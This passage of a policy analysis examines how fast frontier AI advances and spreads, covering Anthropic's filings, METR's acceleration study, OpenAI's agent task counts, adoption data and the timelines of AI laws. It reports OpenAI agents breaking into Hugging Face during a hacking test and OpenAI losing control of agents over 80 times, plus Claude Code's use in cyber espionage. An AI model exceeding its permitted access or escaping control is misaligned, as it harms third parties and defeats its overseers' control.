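Anthropic's limits on military use have been costly in another way. The company would not let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warns that other customers may now delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic put a limit on use ahead of sales, but the dispute was about how customers use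 its models, not how fast it develops them.

On Zvi's reading of one passage, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That would give it a commercial reason to pursue the kind of progress that it also says could outrun its safety work. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says investors are funding "a race to more autonomous AI" while the company admits that capability could outpace safety.

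Lawyers draft these warnings partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. A warning that safety could reduce profits is therefore weak evidence that the company has sacrificed safety. The postponed training run and the revenue from rule-breakers are stronger evidence, because Anthropic reports them as facts.

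### Other work for training chips

The strongest reason to doubt the lock-in argument is that a pause in training need not leave chips idle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research and customers, and that the company says demand has historically exceeded supply. In the first half of 2026, paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute by cost. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, and free users accounted for the rest.

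The third-quarter bill for short-term compute suggests what those chips could be worth. If Anthropic had used enough of its research chips to serve customers, it might have avoided much of that cost and made an operating profit.

The savings have limits. Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it could be left with unsuitable leased equipment. Buyers for so much extra capacity could also be hard to find. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI services is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises the amount sold by only slightly more than 10%. Once a company has served waiting customers, it can sell more only by cutting prices, which barely raises its revenue. Existing models also become harder to sell as rivals improve theirs. Redeploying chips could therefore pay for a pause of some months more easily than one of several years.

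The share of compute available for such a switch varies between companies and over time. According to estimates collected by Gan, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. A laboratory that already uses most of its chips to serve customers has fewer to redeploy, but a training pause would also leave a smaller share of its chips idle.

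### Whether more compute means faster progress

The lock-in argument also assumes that spending sets the pace of AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputes part of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that better algorithms have driven recent gains in capability more than extra compute has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

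If Kaplan is right, a company could cut its construction budget and still make rapid progress for a while, so the spending cut that fund managers expected would not necessarily slow AI. Money still speeds up research because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account is first-hand, but it covers only one company's models, and other laboratories may depend more on very large training runs.

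### Which links are documented

Anthropic's filings document the fixed payments, the higher price of flexible contracts, and the company's view that its sales depend on more capable models. These give Anthropic a financial reason to move quickly, but other concerns can outweigh it. Anthropic postponed a training run while these contracts were in force, and Altman has said that a security breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Depreciation gives companies a reason to keep their chips busy, whether with training new models or with other work.

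The influence of share prices and household wealth is still an inference, and the fund managers' answers are evidence against the simplest version of it. The industry's campaign spending is documented, but its effect on AI laws is unproven. The public evidence supports the claim that money makes slowing down more expensive, but not that it makes slowing down impossible. It includes no case of a laboratory refusing to slow down because a payment was due or its shares might fall, though internal records might contain such a case.

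## Measurements of how fast frontier AI advances and spreads

The drawbacks of slowing down matter only if frontier AI is moving fast, and company spending is a poor guide to its speed. The speed of improvement also differs from the speed of adoption, since a laboratory can improve its models quickly while most people and businesses change little about how they work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

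METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a laboratory's pace. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the test scores of unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

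The main measurement relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A single benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top, so METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In Epoch AI's method, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers choose the values that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare an old model with a new one even if the two were tested on few of the same benchmarks. Index points measure test performance, so a ten-point gain does not make a model ten per cent more useful.

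Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's result ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9 under different reasonable choices about the calculation. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has doubled its pace.

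METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research, and AI mostly assists them. It cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

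Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In an earlier survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished the speed of work from its value, because people with a fast assistant may take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

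Counts of computer code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase would imply that each researcher's output had at least doubled, if the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if the calculation is right, a company may not progress twice as fast, because its researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

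### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that this had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If so, publishing some of the facts that the public needs in order to judge the acceleration would also speed up AI development.

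An earlier case suggests how much a public summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not have told from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

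METR reported some weaknesses in its process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

The estimate of the acceleration may be too high if the index gives too much weight to tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low if growth is still speeding up as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic improvements would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

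### OpenAI's count of completed tasks

OpenAI measures the share of research tasks that its AI agents finish without help. An agent is a model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

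OpenAI and METR both found a doubling, but METR compared how fast successive models gained points, while OpenAI compared success rates in two different months. A success rate cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. If researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, success would rise even with the same model, while the figures would understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

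Agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to customers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

According to the same report, the researchers who work on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

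OpenAI also has its own version of the Epoch index, which is closer to what METR used. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This makes it risky to assume that every laboratory has doubled its pace. It does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the two periods overlap and the comparison leaves out the slower progress before late 2024. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

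### What benchmarks miss about messy work

Most benchmarks set a clear goal and have a computer mark the result. At work, people often have to find out what the goal is, deal with old systems and meet their colleagues' unwritten standards. OpenAI's researchers also say their agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

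In early 2025, METR had experienced programmers work on their own software projects, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. AI already did well on coding benchmarks, but the programmers took 19% longer when they used it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed it had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since, and in February 2026 METR (2026) judged that AI probably now makes programmers faster.

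METR could not determine from its newer experiment how much AI changed participants' speed. It had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Anyone who tries to measure AI's effect on ordinary work will face similar problems, since fewer and fewer people can serve as a comparison group that works without AI.

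### Release dates and unreleased models

The table gives the time between some of the main releases at three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Releases | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 13 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 (March 2024) | 8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4 (May 2025) | 14 months |
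| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | under 3 months |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview (April 2026, limited release) | 2 months |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023) to Gemini 2 (December 2024) | 12 months |
| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 11 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic now release important models more often, while Google's numbered generations have stayed about a year apart. Version numbers are an imperfect guide to the pace of progress, however, because companies choose them, and OpenAI released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because improvements that would have waited for a later release come out sooner. In April 2026, Epoch AI accounted for this by analysing the data in several ways, including one that spread each improvement over the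 days between releases. Three of its four measures still showed an acceleration. Epoch AI linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

A single release can also give a misleading picture of how fast AI is advancing. Mythos Preview was so far ahead of earlier Claude models that some observers thought a new trend had started. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was much larger. Anthropic could not increase model size that much every two months.

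Outsiders also see new models later than developers do. When METR published its study on 5 November, Anthropic had three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training the first of them in July, so its staff were at least three months ahead of the public. They may have been further ahead, because they can run their models with far more compute than most customers can afford.

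This gap affects the measurements. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for its acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the reading that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which one could argue from public models alone. The gap is also why some proposals would limit how companies use new models for their own research.

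### How quickly people and businesses take up AI

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet reached 20% adoption two years after its commercial opening, and the personal computer reached the same level three years after the first mass-market model.

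Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on what counts as use. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and 9.7% in August 2025. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only about a third had begun to extend it across the company. The Census Bureau asked a narrower question than McKinsey, and its sample includes many very small firms.

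Programmers have adopted AI faster. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show signs of work by coding agents more than doubled in the months after late 2025, according to Anthropic. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week on it. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $14 billion in February 2026 to $68 billion in the third quarter.

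Revenue can rise because existing customers use more AI as well as because new customers arrive. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, but the top tenth used about $23,000 or more. A technology can become very important in a few workplaces while most people use it only occasionally.

Earlier technologies often took decades to change how people worked. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant waiting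 until they built a new factory.

### The argument that slow diffusion gives society time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, expect AI to follow a similar path. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of useful products, the first use of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws slowly change to take advantage of them. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up diffusion. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt new tools cautiously, and each needs experience that a laboratory cannot provide.

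Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because AI affects most people only when someone puts it to use. That would give society time to notice and correct mistakes. They give little weight to the early adoption figures because most people used the tools infrequently. By August 2024, 40% of adults had tried generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

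Some of the 2026 evidence fits this view. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the serving-system code they attempt, even though the company has the incentive and skill to make them work. Other businesses will need time to learn which tasks they can safely hand over. Anthropic's revenue fits less well, since customers who were only experimenting would be unlikely to raise their spending almost fivefold in about half a year.

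Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits AI laboratories less well, because they build the tools and can use them at once, with little need to wait for a supplier, regulator or customer. For each OpenAI researcher, agents did half a working day's work per day in May and 5.7 working days' work per day in October. If AI research by AI matters as much as METR thinks, adoption by a few thousand people could change the pace of the whole field, even if hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better models would still change little outside the field until those slower institutions adopted them.

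### Effects that do not wait for wide adoption

That reply works for uses that need an institution's consent, but criminals and spies don't ask for consent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers that Anthropic believed were backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. AI did 80–90% of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. The victims did not need to adopt AI to be affected. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work, but attackers can tolerate failures that a hospital could not.

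In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The break-in did not require anyone outside the laboratory to misuse a model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, which OpenAI partly attributes to the events of July.

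Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such dangers by arguing that defenders can use the same AI to find weaknesses first, and that society should invest in resilience instead of trying to restrict who has powerful models. This is a serious answer for software, because a company can search its own code before an attacker does. But every organisation that runs the software then has to install the repair, and many small firms, hospitals and local governments do that slowly. The slow adoption that the argument for having time relies on therefore also delays these defences.

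## Timelines of law: how fast governments have responded

Slow adoption helps society only if governments use the time it gives them. By early December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed general laws on frontier AI, but the US Congress had not. One measure of their speed is the number of months from a law's formal proposal to the first day a company must obey any part of it.

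### From proposal to first duty

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including frontier models. The state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) apply only to companies that build the largest models. They target catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

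| Law or proposal | Proposed | Adopted or signed | First binding duty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first bans | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 46 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (first planned for August 2026) | 80 (first planned as 64) |
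| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 88 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 from signature |
| Federal ten-year ban on state AI laws | May 2025 | Senate removed it, July 2025 | None | – |
| Federal ban in the defence bill | November 2025 | Congress left it out | None | – |

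The Illinois count starts at the governor's signature, so it leaves out the bill's time in the legislature.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites the AI Act's three-year passage as a sign that lawmaking takes years while the technology changes within months. California was much quicker, partly because its legislators had already considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from that first bill, California took 23 months, about the same as New York.

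SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Before the law took effect in January 2026, such commitments were voluntary. Less than six weeks later, on 10 February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, was using the law to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

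Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, starting in January 2028. New York requires only one, when a company first becomes large enough for the law to apply. Published summaries differ on when the rest of the Illinois law takes effect. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that only disclosure statements and a ban on false statements begin in January 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents begin in January 2028. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the 2028 date only for audits. If the first account is right, the most important duties apply 18 months after the law was signed, rather than six.

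### Months converted into models

Anthropic's main releases between November 2025 and April 2026 came about two and a half months apart. At that pace, a developer would make about nine releases in New York's 22 months. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 came 13 months apart, so the same period would cover only about 1.7 whole-number generations. At these rates, the EU's 52-month wait for its rules on general-purpose models would cover about 21 releases or four generations, although developers released models less often for most of that period.

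These numbers matter more for some rules than for others. A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it applies to whatever model the company builds next, so nine releases don't necessarily make it obsolete. Rules that describe a particular kind of system become outdated sooner. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations, when ChatGPT was already spreading.

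### Europe's postponement

The EU moved faster when it wanted to delay the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed a package of amendments on 19 November 2025, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendments took effect eight months after they were proposed and six days before the deadline they were meant to postpone. The original Act took 38 months from proposal to adoption.

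The EU delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that companies should not have to comply before technical standards and guidelines existed. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her as saying this was "not about backing down", but notes media reports that large technology firms had lobbied for easier rules. But Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

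*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. Supporters of stricter rules could accept the second point without the first, because a delay that produces no standards would leave companies just as unprepared in 2027.

The postponement has limited bearing on frontier AI because the high-risk duties mostly concern particular uses, such as hiring and credit. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, though the Act did not let the Commission fine those models' developers until a year later. The amendments also banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, about 13 months after the Commission proposed the package, so the EU can add a narrow rule in roughly a year.

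### Washington against the states

In the United States, much of the federal effort has gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, a similar provision appeared in plans for the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General (2025) joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposing it, and Congress left it out.

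President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order linked states' eligibility for broadband funding to their AI laws and told the Federal Communications Commission to begin work on a national disclosure standard, according to Digital Policy Alert. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July. Nineteen months after the first attempt, Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws.

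The case for a single national law is that companies would otherwise face many different rules. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the December order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states contain about 20% of Americans but 40% of the country's AI market, which makes their rules a de facto national standard. Defenders of a national law could also object on democratic grounds that most Americans had no vote on that standard.

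Opponents worry about what would replace the state laws. In June 2025, while the ten-year ban was still under consideration, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a weak federal law could do as much harm as no law. If it required only basic disclosure and stopped states from going further, companies could carry on as before with the government's approval.

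In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state rules into a federal law that overrides them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that Congress could cancel state laws on the day it passed such a bill, while the federal tests, definitions and auditors would take years to build. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is running.

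### Delay after a law passes

Writing the detailed rules for a law can take years after it is passed. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, signed in March 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which published a draft rule in April 2024.

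CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline for the CIRCIA cyber incident reporting rule, then its own target of May 2026. It had planned public meetings for that spring, but a gap in its department's funding forced it to postpone them until June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It then missed a September target and sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October. Nobody has to report anything under the rule until it is published and takes effect, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that this will happen in early 2027, almost five years after the president signed the law.

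Some of this delay was spent on deliberation, but the funding gap added delay without informing anyone. More than 1,200 people took part in the June meetings, and the agency had many written comments to read on a rule that could cover about 316,000 organisations.

Frontier AI laws have a similar problem with definitions. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the cyber law, the incidents companies must report still had no settled definition, and OpenAI's proposed "critical safety incident" could face the same delay. California reduced the delay by writing SB 53's main duties into the law itself, and they took effect three months after the governor signed it.

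### Comparison with earlier technologies

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took even longer than the AI Act to go from proposal to first obligations, so by this measure the EU was not unusually slow with AI. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and companies had to comply from May 2018, 76 months later. The AI Act's first bans applied 46 months after it was proposed, and its first duties for frontier developers applied after 52 months.

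In the United States, President Johnson proposed federal car safety standards in March 1966, and the first ones, including a requirement for seat belts, applied to new cars from January 1968. Those 22 months match New York's record on AI. But Americans had been buying the mass-produced Model T since 1908, almost 60 years before the rules took effect.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and SB 53 took effect after 38 months. Governments have responded to AI far sooner than they did to the car. But AI has also spread and improved far faster, so the earlier response does not mean fewer people were exposed to the technology before the rules took effect.

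### Orders and promises

A president can act in days. Trump's December 2025 order took effect when he signed it. In June 2026 he ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and a White House official told Semafor that they met the 1 August deadline.

Moving this quickly limited public scrutiny. The White House did not publish the framework, so nobody outside government could weigh the reasons for it. Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had not seen its details before officials called them to a briefing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written by a group of advocates, asked the president on 9 September to release the framework and develop the system openly.

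Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a wide-ranging order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later, on his first day back in office. A company that plans data centres years ahead has little reason to redesign its safety procedures around a rule that may last only one presidential term.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026, relies on promises. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and send the results to an independent committee of the board.

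The companies first set deadlines in December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The companies should therefore have auditors three months after signing the accord, a year before Illinois requires its first audits.

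The Illinois audits, however, will have legal force. A company that breaks the state's law could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal duty and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Meeting the December deadline would show that the companies had hired auditors, but not that the auditors could find or stop a dangerous model.

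### Suing under existing law

Critics of the pacing problem point out that AI has never operated outside the law. General rules on negligence, fraud and defective products apply to a new technology from its first day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued legal advisories to this effect in early 2025, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. In November 2025, people who said ChatGPT had caused them or their relatives psychological harm brought seven product liability cases against OpenAI.

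Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026 under general laws (PPC Land, 2026). These include negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product even if the maker was careful. Both can apply to an AI system that the legislature did not foresee.

California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company announced the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and filed the suit on 16 November. Both of his claims rest on general law, although SB 53 had been in force since January. One accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community.

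OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each case as one violation, the penalty would be around $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company much more.

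Lawsuits can take years to resolve. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020, accusing it of monopolising social networking, and lost in November 2025. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that the judge relied on changes in the market since 2020, including competition from TikTok, and that many commentators concluded that antitrust cases cannot keep pace with technology. Injury cases should suffer less from this problem, because a person whom a chatbot harmed in 2025 still has the same claim in 2030, even if the market has changed.

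Liability is a standing safeguard when companies take more care because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Companies can choose how to prevent that harm, so liability does not go out of date when the technology changes. Khan considers liability the backstop that would give a federal law's other duties real consequences, provided that Congress does not grant companies a general exemption from it. OpenAI's proposal mentions liability for severe harm only as a principle and leaves others to write a workable standard.

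Liability usually comes only after the damage is done, and victims must prove what caused their injury, which is hard when the evidence is inside the company. Bonta says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about its incidents. No company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters ordinary harms better than catastrophes.

### The risk of fixing the wrong thing

Passing laws faster would not help if they regulated the wrong thing. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the AI Act took too long and will be hard to amend, but also that it may be premature and could commit the EU's institutions to a path that does not match how AI develops.

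The state laws' definition of a frontier model may already be outdated. Illinois's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Kaplan reported that some of the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier in 2026 stayed below that threshold. A developer that has trained one larger model would still fall under the law, but its smaller models could escape the duties that apply to each new frontier model. Legislators chose a number that was easy to measure, and better algorithms have weakened its link to what a model can do.

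TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Khan is more sympathetic to regulation but accepts that some of the worst risks, including loss of control, still lack agreed tests and qualified assessors. Disclosure rules are safer to pass early than audit requirements, because companies already publish much of the material and what they disclose can help legislators write better rules later.

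### Unable or unwilling

The delay in Congress looks more like a choice than an inability to act. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar rules because many of them were captive to the industry. He is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, and he leaves out politicians who sincerely believe that early regulation would hold back a valuable technology. Under either explanation, Washington could have acted. The December order and the European postponement also show governments moving quickly towards goals they had chosen.

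Some legislators who have acted still think government is too slow. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of all three state laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It said AI's advances were "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" and asked the laboratories to agree on a way to pace themselves while legislatures caught up. The word "current" leaves room for governments to speed up, but the sponsors, who had the best record among American legislators of passing frontier AI laws, did not expect laws alone to arrive in time.

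### What European experts expected

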